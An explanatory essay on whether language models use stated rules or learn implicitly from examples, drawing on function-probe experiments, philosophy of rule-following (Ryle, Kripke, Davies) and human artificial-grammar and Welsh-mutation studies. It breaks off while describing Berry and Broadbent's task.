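# Explicit and Implicit Understanding in Language Models: Applying a Stated Rule and Learning from Examples

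## Stated rules, examples and the question between them

Psychologists and linguists distinguish explicit knowledge of a rule, which a person can put into words, from implicit knowledge, which shows only in what the person does. A four-year-old who forms English plurals correctly has implicit knowledge of the rule, while an adult who has just read about plurals in a grammar book has explicit knowledge and may still make mistakes when speaking. Researchers now ask whether anything like this distinction holds for large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user can give a model a rule in words, or show it a few worked examples without stating the rule. Models often succeed either way, but it is much less clear whether the two successes show the same kind of understanding, or how researchers could test this.

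### What a language model is

A language model is a system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, take the string "so long and thanks for" as their example: a good model assigns a high probability to "all" as the next word and a low one to "of". To produce text, a computer picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the string, and runs the model again on the longer string. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

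A neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, computes the probabilities. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion trained numbers, called parameters, most of which are weights.

In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens in Llama's case, and adjust its weights to improve its predictions. To predict well, the network has to learn more than grammar. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, the word that comes after "The square root of 4 is" depends on arithmetic. Later training, or post-training, adapts the pretrained model for use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its main forms as further training on chosen datasets and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others.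 Post-training often includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions paired with good responses. A model's readiness to follow a stated instruction therefore comes partly from deliberate training to do so.

The prompt is the text that a user gives the trained model. The model responds by predicting the next word, as it did in training. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable next word, and after "Charles" so is "Darwin". The prompt does not change the weights. If a user explains a rule on Monday and starts a new conversation on Tuesday, the weights hold no trace of the explanation unless the developer has since trained the model on Monday's text.

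Within a single conversation, though, a prompt can greatly change what a model does. In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior caused by its prompt, with no change to its weights. Some researchers use the term only for learning from examples, as Ma and Xu do in *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025). Others also include learning from instructions, as Yang, Guo and colleagues do in *From Copying to Composition* (2026). The broader definition is better for comparing instructions with examples because it leaves open whether both involve learning.

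A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. The model predicts each new word from the text so far, so the written steps can carry intermediate results forward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two responses to a riddle whose answer is coffee. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" immediately, then justified that answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before choosing coffee beans. The first model's justification looks like reasoning, but it could not have helped produce the answer because it came afterwards.

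A model answers directly when it writes no reasoning before its answer. Many current models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off, but the setting is not always reliable. A claim that a model answered directly therefore needs a token count to support it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists several models whose providers apply reasoning regardless of what the user requests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B averaged about 3,500 tokens per question with reasoning switched off, and about as many with it on. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged six tokens in both settings, so it did no reasoning even with reasoning switched on.

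### One function and two prompts

A small piece of school algebra makes the question concrete. Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, compared several ways of getting a model to carry out a task, and one of their tasks used functions of the form f(x) = ax + b. One of the functions was

f(x) = 20x − 13.

Suppose one prompt states the formula f(x) = 20x − 13 and asks for f(15). The answer is 20 × 15 − 13 = 287. Another prompt leaves out the formula and shows pairs of inputs and outputs, such as (9, 167) and (4, 67), before asking what output belongs to 15. The answer is again 287. The formula is a stated rule, which is a general instruction or description that determines the right output for new inputs. Each pair is an example, or demonstration, which is an input shown with its output.

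In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the model gives a probability p(y | x, D) to each possible output y, where x is the query (here 15) and D is whatever in the prompt specifies the task. D can be the formula or the set of pairs. The weights and the correct y are the same in both cases. Someone who sees only the output "287" cannot tell which D the model had or how the model used it.

Several processes lead to 287. With the formula in the prompt, the model can apply it by multiplying 15 by 20 and subtracting 13. With only the pairs, it can infer the formula first and then apply it. The output rises by 100, from 67 to 167, as the input rises by 5, from 4 to 9, so a is 20. Since 20 × 4 is 80 and the output for 4 is 67, b is −13. This inference assumes that the function is a straight line, which the pairs do not establish, because infinitely many curves pass through the same two points.

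A model might also look for the shown input closest to 15 and reuse its output. With the pairs above, that gives 167, which is wrong, so a correct answer here would be evidence against this simple form of copying. But if the prompt had shown (14, 267) and (16, 307), a model could have reached 287 by averaging the two outputs, without working out the slope. Liu and colleagues drew both the query and the five example inputs in their test set at random from the 41 whole numbers from −20 to 20. If the draws were independent, about 12% of the prompts included the query's own input among the examples, so a model could answer them correctly by copying the matching output.

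Statisticians have exact versions of both strategies. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) compares the predictions of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with those of least squares and a nearest-neighbour method, using transformers trained on linear functions. Least squares finds the best-fitting linear function and uses it to calculate the answer, while the nearest-neighbour method averages the outputs of the most similar examples. The two methods can agree on one query and differ widely on the next, so a suitable set of queries can show which of them a model resembles.

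A model can predict well without having worked out a and b. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) distinguishes giving good outputs for new inputs from determining the values of a and b from the data, both of which people call learning a linear function. The small transformers in that study gave good outputs, but the study found strong evidence that none of them determined a and b, or used a technique such as linear regression that would have done so. These networks were trained only for this task, so the result does not automatically apply to a commercial chatbot.

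Finally, a model may have learned the answer in pretraining. This is unlikely for 20x − 13, which has no everyday use. It is very likely for f(x) = (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, because weather reports and recipes put 15 °C next to 59 °F so often that a model could memorize the pair. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, applied the temperature formula correctly in 33% of cases and the similar but unfamiliar (7/5)x + 31 in 0%. It could join the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, and the second letters 3% of the time.

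Reasoning models have closed much of this gap. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), OpenAI's o1 scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters. Familiarity still had some effect on ciphers that replace each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet. When the hidden sentence was improbable, o1 did better with the common shift than with a rare one. So familiarity matters less than it did in 2023, but experimenters still have to rule it out.

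Ordinary prompts tend to mix these sources. In one condition, Liu and colleagues gave the model the true function followed by a list of examples, so they measured success with the rule and examples together. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, faced the same problem with grammar books, which researchers give to models to see whether they can learn a new language from explanations. Grammar books are full of translated sentences, so a model may learn from those and get nothing from the explanations. It may also have seen the language, or a related one, in pretraining. They therefore wrote test items that distinguish between what a model could learn from the translated sentences and what it could learn from the explanations, and they enciphered French and Latin into languages that no model could have seen.

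A correct answer is weak evidence of how the model reached it. Yang and colleagues make this point about in-context learning in general, so they build prompts in which copying and rule use lead to different answers. Their prompts define endings for made-up words, with one ending meaning "big", another "one" and another "many". The model sees a "big one" and must form a "big many". It produces one word if it combines the definitions and a different word if it reuses the ending of the nearest example. Most of the informative experiments in this field use some version of this method.

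### Explicit use, implicit learning and implicit reasoning

The words "explicit" and "implicit" have several meanings in this literature, and two definitions are needed before the evidence can be read consistently.

Explicit use of a rule is behaviour that depends on the content of a stated rule and changes as that content changes. Changing the rule in the prompt can establish such use, which one correct answer cannot do. If the formula becomes 20x − 12, the answer for 15 should change to 288, and if it becomes 19x − 13, the answer should change to 272. A model that keeps answering 287 was not using the formula, even though 287 was correct for the original. The definition does not require consciousness, and it leaves open whether the model follows the rule in the stronger sense that philosophers contrast with merely conforming to it.

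Implicit learning is learning from examples to behave as a rule requires, without being told the rule. The examples may be in the prompt or in the training data, so implicit learning only partly overlaps with in-context learning. The term comes from psychology. Ma and Xu trace it to Arthur Reber's 1967 work, which showed that people can extract patterns from artificial grammars without being conscious of doing so. For human learners, this lack of awareness is part of the definition. There is no agreed way to establish whether a language model has such awareness, so the definition for models refers only to the material the model was given to learn from.

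Suppose a model sees the pairs, writes "the function is 20x − 13" in its chain of thought, and then answers 287. Under this definition, it has learned implicitly because no one gave it the rule, but a psychologist watching a person do the same would say that the person had worked out the rule explicitly. Liu and colleagues treat this as a separate procedure, instruction inference, in which the model first proposes a description of the task and then answers with that description in its context. Once the model has written the formula, it can use it as it would use one from a teacher. A model can therefore learn from examples and then explicitly use a rule within a single response, which is another reason to record whether it answered directly.

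*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses "implicit reasoning" for multi-step inference that a model carries out internally, without writing out the steps. This is separate from how the model got the rule. A model that receives the formula and immediately replies "287" has reasoned implicitly, but it has also used a stated rule explicitly if its answers change with the formula. A model that receives only pairs and writes out the slope calculation has reasoned explicitly about a rule that nobody stated.

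Researchers have several ways of distinguishing these possibilities, many of them adapted from experiments on people. They give a model the rule alone, or add examples and measure how much the rule and the examples each contribute to accuracy. They show examples that contradict the rule, or that fit two rules equally well, and see how the model answers a new case. They ask the model what rule it is using and compare the reply with its answers. They also train models on statements or on examples and test what transfers, and they examine the activity that each kind of prompt produces inside the network.

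## What it means to follow a rule rather than merely conform to it

A system conforms to a rule when its outputs are the ones the rule requires, whatever produces them. A printed table of answers can conform to f(x) = 20x − 13 for every number in the table. Following a rule takes something more, and philosophers disagree about what that is. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) illustrates the difference with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If the network sorts them correctly, it conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and equally to the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which of the two rules its output fits, but would not explain why it gives that output.

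### Three senses of "explicit"

People who call a rule "explicit" may mean that the input contains a statement of it, that the system can state it, or that the system is conscious of it. All three are true of a pupil who reads a formula, repeats it and thinks about it while working, but in other cases some can be true without the others.

Neither receiving a rule nor being able to state it requires consciousness. When a user types 20x − 13 into a spreadsheet, the program applies the formula to a column of numbers and displays it on request, but hardly anyone believes that the program is conscious of it. A pupil who works out the same rule from pairs of numbers is conscious of it and can state it, though nobody told it to her. A network that can output only numerals may receive the formula as input but be unable to state it. Someone who has lost speech and writing after a stroke may be well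 aware of the rules of a card game but unable to express them in words.

Experimenters can include the rule in a language model's input or leave it out, and they can test whether the model can state it, but these experiments don't provide evidence about whether the model is conscious of the rule.

Dienes and Perner's 1999 psychological analysis helps to show why. As they restate it in a later chapter, *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, a state represents something if it has the function of indicating it. A representation makes a distinction explicit if the thing doing the representing goes into different states on the two sides of that distinction. The rest of the content is implicit. Their example is a device that goes into one state in front of a cat and another in front of a dog. It represents the difference between cat and dog explicitly. It also indicates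 that *this* animal is a cat, but none of its states marks this animal as opposed to that one, so that part is implicit. Similarly, a bee's dance represents the direction of the nectar explicitly, because its angle varies with the direction, but leaves implicit that the dance is about nectar, because nothing in the dance varies with that fact.

Knowledge can be more or less explicit. Suppose an experimenter flashes the word "butter" too briefly for a person to notice it. On Dienes and Perner's account, the person may represent only the meaning *butter*, without connecting it to any word on the screen. This makes the person more likely to answer "butter" when asked for a milk product, but doesn't let them report which word appeared. With more explicit knowledge, the person represents a whole proposition, that the word in front of them is "butter", and represents it as a fact at a particular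 time. Knowledge is fully explicit when the person also represents their own knowing, as in "I see that the word is butter." Dienes and Perner connect this level with consciousness through the higher-order thought theory, on which a mental state is conscious if the person has a thought about being in it.

Researchers can look for counterparts of the lower levels of explicitness in a model. If some internal state has the function of tracking the slope, and takes one value for 20x − 13 and another for 19x − 13, then the model represents the slope explicitly in Dienes and Perner's sense, whether the slope came from a formula or from example pairs. Writing "I know that the rule is 20x − 13" does not establish that a model has full explicitness, because its training text is full of sentences of that form and it could produce one without having any thought about its own state.

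*What's really doing the work here?* (1999), a commentary on Dienes and Perner's article, objects that much of their theory depends on higher-order thought and not on their account of representation. Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) object that Dienes and Perner explain every observable effect by a representation just explicit enough to produce it, which leaves no role for implicit knowledge. The butter case seems to support their objection, since the explicitly represented meaning makes the answer "butter" more likely. Neither objection challenges the definition of an explicit distinction, though, which is the part of the theory that applies to models.

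### Knowing how to apply what one has been told

A person can memorise a rule and still be unable to use it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) used such cases to attack what he called intellectualism, the view that an action is intelligent because the agent considers true propositions about how to act. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly.

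An intellectualist might reply that the opponent did not really know the maxims, and would play well if he brought the right one to mind at the right moment. Ryle answered that a stupid player is unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needs it. Even if he does by luck, he may not see that it fits the position or how to carry it out. A player can choose and apply a maxim well or badly, and he would also have to choose and apply any further maxim about how to do this.

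Ryle recognised this as a puzzle that Lewis Carroll had published in 1895. In Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the two characters consider a short argument from Euclid:

A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
B. The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
Z. The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept that too, and they write it down as C. The Tortoise accepts C, but points out that he has not yet accepted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. They write this down as D. Achilles says the Tortoise is now logically forced to accept Z, but the Tortoise treats this as another premise to write down, and it becomes E. Months later they have reached a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise has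 still not accepted Z.

According to Ryle, Achilles mistakes the ability to infer for another premise. For Ryle, knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from accepting some statements to accepting another. "Knowing a rule is knowing how", he wrote, and people show that knowledge in what they do with the rule. Such knowledge is more than conformity, because Ryle held that a person who knows the rule can also detect and correct mistakes.

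The regress applies directly to prompts. Suppose a prompt contains f(x) = 20x − 13 and asks for f(15). The model has to replace x with 15. A user could add the instruction "replace x with the number given", but the model would have to apply that instruction too, and an instruction about applying instructions would also have to be applied. Extra instructions often help, because they can break a task into steps that a model carries out more reliably. But at some point the network has to use its weights to produce the next word from the text, without a further instruction to guide it. Hertzberg (2023) makes the point in *Acting Automatically* with assembly instructions, which are useless to someone who does not know how to use a screwdriver.

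So stating the formula does not make the whole process explicit, because using an explicit rule always depends on an ability that the prompt does not state. A model that succeeds with the formula and a model that succeeds with pairs both rely on abilities learned in training. The difference is whether the model applies those abilities to the formula or to the pairs.

Stanley and Williamson (2001) defend intellectualism in *Knowing How*, arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. As *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* summarises their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and knows this "under a practical mode of presentation". The last phrase is meant to distinguish Hannah from someone who has only read about cycling.

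Stanley and Williamson also reject Ryle's regress argument. In a passage quoted in *Against Intellectualism*, they take Ryle to rely on the claims that an intellectualist must say every action requires contemplating a proposition, and that contemplating a proposition is itself an action. They think no single reading makes both claims true, because only intentional actions require knowledge of how to perform them, and people use much of what they know without intentionally contemplating it. For example, someone who knows that turning a knob opens a door usually turns it without stopping to think about that fact. *Against Intellectualism* suggests that an argument similar to Ryle's can succeed, though it does not defend his own version. Philosophers still disagree about how to reconstruct Ryle's argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*.

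The point about prompts holds whichever side is right. Both sides accept that a person can learn every sentence of a cycling manual and still be unable to ride. Ryle thinks this person lacks an ability, while Stanley and Williamson think the person does not grasp the proposition in the practical way. On either view, adding another sentence to the manual would not supply what is missing.

Ryle also objected to philosophers who say that a skilled player who has never heard the maxims knows them "implicitly". He called this a "shuffle". It redescribes the skill as knowledge of propositions, but a fool could know all of those propositions and still play badly. The same objection applies to saying that a model "implicitly knows" a rule because it answers correctly after seeing examples. Unless the phrase refers to something in the model that could explain the answers, it means only that they were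 correct.

### Tacit knowledge as a common cause

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies tried to specify what that something would be. Evans used a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might learn the sentences one at a time, as if from a phrasebook. Another might understand each sentence by understanding its two parts. Both would judge all hundred correctly. But the second speaker has a single state for each name, which helps them understand all ten sentences containing that name. If they lost that state, they would stop understanding all ten sentences, whereas the phrasebook speaker could forget one and keep the other nine.

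For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when a single internal component, a "causal common factor", explains a whole family of its responses. This requires more than conformity, which puts no condition on the system's internal workings, but less than explicit knowledge in the old sense, which requires a stored sentence that a programmer could read.

Budding applies Davies's conditions to language models. One condition is that the system's inputs and outputs have meaning, which words do. The main one is that inputs with a common pattern pass through a common mechanism. Davies added that these inputs must share a feature that sends them to the mechanism, and he denied that typical networks could meet this requirement. The pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so they share no single feature that the mechanism could respond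 to. Budding replies that the theory doesn't require an identical feature. Language models turn words into embeddings, lists of numbers in which words with similar meanings get similar values, and this similarity can send related inputs through the same mechanism.

The reply shows how a model could have tacit knowledge, but researchers have to intervene in the network to find out whether it does. If a single component is responsible for a group of related answers, changing it should change all of them and leave other answers alone. Budding's main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited weights in GPT-J, an early language model, to change single facts in its output, so that it located the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. The changes largely carried over to paraphrases of the edited sentence and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged.

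Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so a successful edit does not show where the model stores the fact. Budding also cautions that a single unit can take part in several unrelated processes. The evidence is further limited in what it can show about rules, because the location of one tower, expressed in many ways, is a much narrower pattern than a function that has to give an answer for any number.

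In the corresponding experiment for the function 20x − 13, researchers would look for an internal state that encodes the slope and change it from 20 to 19 without changing the prompt. If this state is the common cause of the model's answers, those for 4, 9 and 15 should change from 67, 167 and 287 to 63, 158 and 272, and its answers about other functions should stay the same. If only the answer for 15 changes, the model has something closer to a list of separate answers than a rule.

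Tacit knowledge in this sense differs from implicit learning, because learning from examples can produce either a common cause or a collection of separate answers. A stated formula can also produce a common cause, if the model turns it into one state that governs all its answers. The same test inside the network therefore applies to both kinds of prompt.

### Plus and quus

W. V. Quine questioned the idea of tacit rules by asking what makes it true that speakers are guided by one unstated set of rules when many other sets also fit what they do. Budding answers that interventions can distinguish systems that behave alike. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt, which no discovery about past behaviour could settle. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's doubt to the testing of language models.

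Imagine a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Faced with 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions, so the sceptic argues that, going by what they have meant by "plus" until now, 5 is as good an answer to "68 plus 57" as 125. The sceptic accepts that adding 68 and 57 gives 125, but asks what fact about the person makes it true that their word "plus" stood for addition. Barman and colleagues distinguish this question about what the person meant all along from the problem of induction, which concerns what will happen next.

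The most natural reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125 even before anyone asked for 68 + 57, so they meant plus. Barman and colleagues object that the person cannot know whether the disposition was for plus or for quus, but this objection is weak because a disposition may exist whether or not anyone knows about it. Mistakes are a bigger problem for the reply. People are disposed to forget to carry in long sums, and if dispositions fixed the meaning of "plus", their wrong answers would be right answers to some other function. A language model also has definite dispositions, since its weights determine the probability of every possible answer to every prompt it can take in, including 68 + 57. But the weights do not determine which of its outputs are errors, because that requires a standard from outside the model.

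Barman and colleagues also consider a reply to the sceptic from learning theory. A learner can start by assuming that a general claim is true and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This learner changes its mind at most once and ends up with the right verdict, even over infinitely many cases. But the procedure works only if the words of the claim keep the same meaning as the cases accumulate, which the sceptic questions.

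Kripke's own reply, which he took from Wittgenstein, is that shared practice sets the standard. The answer 125 is correct because it stands up to correction by a community of people who add. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, summarise Wittgenstein's argument that any interpretation of a rule can itself be interpreted in different ways, so a rule gets its force from how people learn it, use it and correct one another. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies a similar view to language models and concludes that the standards of correctness lie entirely with the human users, however capable the model becomes.

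If Fenoglio is right, no behavioural test could show that a model follows a rule in the full sense, because rule-following depends on the model's standing in a practice, not on its capacities. Fenoglio accepts this consequence. Barman and colleagues point out that although a community can settle which answer is correct, the appeal to practice doesn't explain what enables anyone to produce it. They also note that a speaker is continually corrected, whereas a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments.

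Barman and colleagues therefore conclude that success on any finite test does not establish that a model has acquired the rule. A model's training data is a finite history of use, like the sums the person had done before seeing 68 + 57. Success on new items shows that the model agrees with the intended rule on those items too, and adding harder items only makes the finite list longer.

Barman and colleagues trained several models on addition, and some of the results resemble quus. Lucie-7B, an open model trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6% of sums right within that range, but only 13.6% with one or two extra digits and 2.3% with three or four. A test that stopped at 30 digits would have made it look like a competent adder. Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model trained on up to 20 digits, got 76% right within its range and none beyond it. With position markers that helped it line up the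 columns of digits, it got 73% right with one or two extra digits and 34% with three or four. The training range was still 20 digits, so the improvement came from how the model encoded the sums, not from longer examples. Both models are small by current standards, so their failures are weak evidence about how far the leading systems can add. But they show that a network can agree with addition throughout a large range and depart from it just outside.

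It seems right that no finite test can prove a model is following a rule, but the same is true of children, whom teachers credit with addition after a few dozen sums. Barman and colleagues also say that we should not expect models to learn rules from finite use. This does not follow, because people have only finite use to learn from as well. How far a given network extends a rule is an empirical question. The tests they recommend, which require a model to write a general expression and then apply it to new numbers, are more demanding than ordinary benchmarks, but they are also finite, and one uses 214 pairs of word problems.

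A finite test can rule out particular rival rules. A correct answer to a sum with a number above 57 rules out quus as Kripke defined it, but not a function that departs from addition at a thousand. Evidence about the mechanism can rule out many rivals at once. A model that adds column by column, using the same components for each column, has no part that would make it depart from addition at 57 or at a thousand. A sceptic can still object that mechanisms break down, and that we need an outside standard to distinguish a breakdown from correct working. An experimenter who has already chosen addition as the standard does not need to answer this objection, because the experimenter is asking whether the model matches addition, how far, and by what means.

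### Whether stating the rule avoids the problem

A stated rule might seem to avoid Kripke's problem because it names the function instead of leaving it to be guessed. Examples can be continued in many ways. Ghojogh and Ghojogh continue the series 2, 4, 8 with 16, with 10 and, using a cubic formula, with 7004. The statement "double the last number" rules out 10 and 7004.

It does so, however, only for someone who takes "double" in the usual way, because Kripke's problem also applies to the words and signs in the statement. Let "quimes" agree with multiplication when both numbers are below 57 and give 5 otherwise. A model that treated the multiplication in 20x − 13 as quimes would still answer 287 for 15, but for 60 it would answer 5 − 13, which is −8, instead of 1187. The user could explain multiplication as repeated addition, and addition in terms of counting, but "addition" and "counting"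 could be misread in the same way. Carroll's regress concerns the step from a rule to its application, while Kripke's concerns what the rule means, but in both cases adding another sentence only postpones the difficulty.

Moving the problem still helps in practice, because the formula replaces an open choice among functions with a doubt about multiplication and subtraction, which appear in an enormous number of the model's other training texts. An experimenter can also check those operations separately, by asking for 20 × 60 before asking for f(60). If the model multiplies correctly and still gets f(60) wrong, the problem is probably how it uses the formula, not how it interprets the signs.

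Even when a model interprets a stated rule as intended, it may be unable to carry it out fully. When Barman and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a step-by-step procedure for checking whether every number in a list is positive, the model did better on short and medium lists but still failed on long ones.

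## How experiments on people separate rule use from learning by example

Long before language models existed, psychologists tried to tell whether people who answered correctly had used a rule or relied on remembered examples. They gave learners a rule, a set of examples or both, then measured how the learners treated new cases and what they could say about their answers. Researchers have since repeated some of these experiments on language models.

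### Artificial grammars

In 1967 Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters that looked arbitrary but came from a finite-state grammar, which is a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the start to an exit and writing down each letter produces a grammatical string. One such grammar yields MVT, MTTV and VXVRXR. Reber waited until people had memorised the strings to tell them that the strings followed rules. He then asked them to judge whether each of 44 new strings was grammatical. They got 79% right but could not state the rules, according to *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994), a review of research on learning without awareness.

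Comparing people's scores on this task with chance can be misleading. *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* shows that people with no training favour some answers over others instead of guessing at random. People trained on scrambled strings have fewer of these biases, so they make a better comparison group.

Reber concluded that people have an unconscious mechanism for extracting abstract rules. Shanks and St. John dispute both that people learned rules and that they did so without awareness. They set two conditions for a test of awareness. Under the Information Criterion, the experimenter must ask about the knowledge people actually use. Someone who judges strings by remembering pairs of letters will seem unaware of what they know if the experimenter asks only about the grammar. Under the Sensitivity Criterion, the test must detect all the relevant conscious knowledge,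 or at least as much as the judgment task does. Asking people to describe the rules from memory is a poor test by this standard, because people recognise many things they cannot recall unaided.

In *Synthetic grammar learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) had some participants study whole strings and others study only a list of the letter pairs in those strings. The two groups' judgments of new strings did not differ, although the second group had never seen a whole string from which to work out the grammar. In another experiment, some of the ungrammatical strings contained a forbidden pair, and others had permitted pairs in a forbidden order. On a scale where zero means guessing, people scored 22 at detecting the forbidden pairs but only 7 at detecting the forbidden orders. They could also recognise the pairs they had seen, so the knowledge they used seems to have been conscious. In *Implicit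 Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*, a reply to Reber and another critic, Perruchet and Pacteau (1991) accepted that people also learn three-letter groups.

Reber and his colleagues objected that unconscious knowledge may also affect recognition tests, because a person can pick the right letters without knowing why. Shanks and St. John answered that without such tests, researchers would have only free report, and could not show that it was a sensitive enough test of awareness. Both points seem right, which helps explain why the dispute has lasted. Paul Reber (2013), a different researcher, traces the controversy to defining implicit learning by an absence of awareness, since absence is so hard to prove.

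The best evidence that people learn something abstract comes from changing the symbols between training and test. Altmann and colleagues showed people letter strings and then tested them on sequences of musical tones that followed the same grammar. Exposure to the letters raised correct judgments of the tones by about 5%. Memory for letter pairs cannot explain this, because the tone sequences contain no letters. Shanks and St. John accept that something abstract carried over, but suggest it may be as simple as "the first two symbols are never the same", which people might be able to report if asked.

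Shanks and St. John conclude that no one has convincingly shown unconscious learning, but that learning rules does differ from memorising instances. Mathews and colleagues, for example, used strings of eight letters in which the first four determined the last four. People told to look for rules learned the system readily, while people who only memorised the strings did not learn it at all. The distinction between rules and instances is more useful for research on models than the one between conscious and unconscious learning, because an experimenter can test it without deciding whether the learner is aware of anything.

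### Rules that learners knew and did not apply

Reber's participants were never taught the rules. Ellis (1993), in *Rules and instances in foreign language learning*, compared people who learned a rule with people who only saw examples of it. He used the Welsh soft mutation, in which certain grammatical contexts change the first consonant of a noun. For example, *trwyn* ("nose") stays the same in *ble mae trwyn* ("where is a nose") but becomes *drwyn* in *ei drwyn o* ("his nose"). After *ei* ("his"), c also becomes g and p becomes b, but some letters do not change.

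Fifty-one people who were new to Welsh translated written phrases into English on a computer, which corrected their mistakes and repeated each stage until they completed it without an error. The Random group went straight to 48 phrases in random order. The Rule group first learned 16 nouns, then used dummy words to practise the mutation, a change in a noun's first letter. For example, they had to translate *ei d=== o* as "his t===", because a noun that begins with d after *ei* normally begins with t. The Rule and Instances group practised the same dummy phrases together with two real nouns for each letter. Both taught groups then translated the same 48 phrases. A fourth group learned like the Random group but kept practising until its members had seen about as much Welsh as the taught groups.

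Before starting the 48 phrases, the Rule group had got every noun and every rule right in a complete run. They still made 17 errors on average, compared with 2 in the Rule and Instances group and 54 in the Random group. They often knew the rule but failed to apply it, like Ryle's chess player who could recite the maxims.

Ellis then tested everyone on the dummy phrases, without corrections, and asked them to judge quickly whether real phrases were well formed. The table shows the results for settings that require a mutation.

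| Group | Correct on the rule test | Accepted correct phrases (*ei drwyn o*) | Rejected incorrect phrases (*ei trwyn o*) | Rejected incorrect phrases in a setting introduced later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 93% | 83% | 47% | 46% |
| Rule and Instances | 85% | 91% | 78% | 70% |
| Random | 37% | 79% | 36% | 34% |
| Random with extra practice | 41% | 78% | 39% | 54% |

The Rule group did best on the rule test but accepted about half of the incorrect phrases. Only the Rule and Instances group rejected most of them. Its members were not significantly slower, so they were probably not checking each phrase against the rule step by step. They also did best in a setting they had not been taught, "do you have a".

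Ellis found the opposite pattern in the Random group, who accepted 79% of the correct "his" phrases but scored only 37% on the rule test. He took this to mean that they had working knowledge they could not state. This evidence is weaker because they also accepted 64% of the incorrect phrases, so much of their apparent success came from a tendency to accept phrases whether or not they were correct.

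The design also leaves some doubt about why combining rules and instances was so effective. Ellis never gave anyone a general statement of the mutation in words. All the groups had seen real phrases by the time of the tests, so none had only the rule. The Rule and Instances group also saw their examples in a helpful order, one letter at a time, and no group saw them in that order without the rule. Ellis thinks this order probably explains at least part of the group's advantage. These problems are easier to avoid with a language model, because a researcher can give it the rule alone in one prompt and the examples alone, in any order, in another.

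### A perfect rule and a misleading resemblance

Ellis's learners sometimes failed to apply a rule they knew, but people can also apply a rule while something else influences their answers. In 1991 Allen and Brooks had people sort drawings of animals into categories. Five features varied from animal to animal, such as how long its neck was and whether it had spots, but the correct category depended on only three of them. In some experiments they told people the rule in advance, for example that animals in one category had long legs, an angular body and spots.

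After practice, people sorted new animals. Some closely resembled a practice animal from the same category, and others resembled one from the opposite category. This should not affect someone who relies only on the rule. Yet people were slower and less accurate when the new animal resembled one from the opposite category, even though they knew the rule and it was never wrong. Shanks and St. John explain that resemblance mattered more when each drawn animal looked distinctive, and the rule mattered more when the animals were made of interchangeable parts.

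In 1989, Nosofsky and colleagues tested people on semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside. They told each of two groups to follow a particular rule, and the rules accounted for 99.5% and 93.6% of the variation in the groups' answers. The participants showed no sign of being able to tell the semicircles they had practised on from new ones, so they seem to have remembered the rule and not the examples.

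Allen and Brooks's participants used the rule they had been given, but their answers also depended on what they had seen before, so explicit use of a rule is a matter of degree. Later tests of rule-based and exemplar-based generalization in models also used cases where following the rule gives one answer and going by similarity to earlier examples gives another.

### Practice, explanation and instruction

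Berry and Broadbent (1984) separated doing a task from describing it. Their participants tried to make a computer "person" friendly. On each turn, the participant chose an attitude, such as "polite", and the computer replied with an attitude of its own. A simple formula determined the computer's attitude from the participant's choice and the computer's previous attitude.

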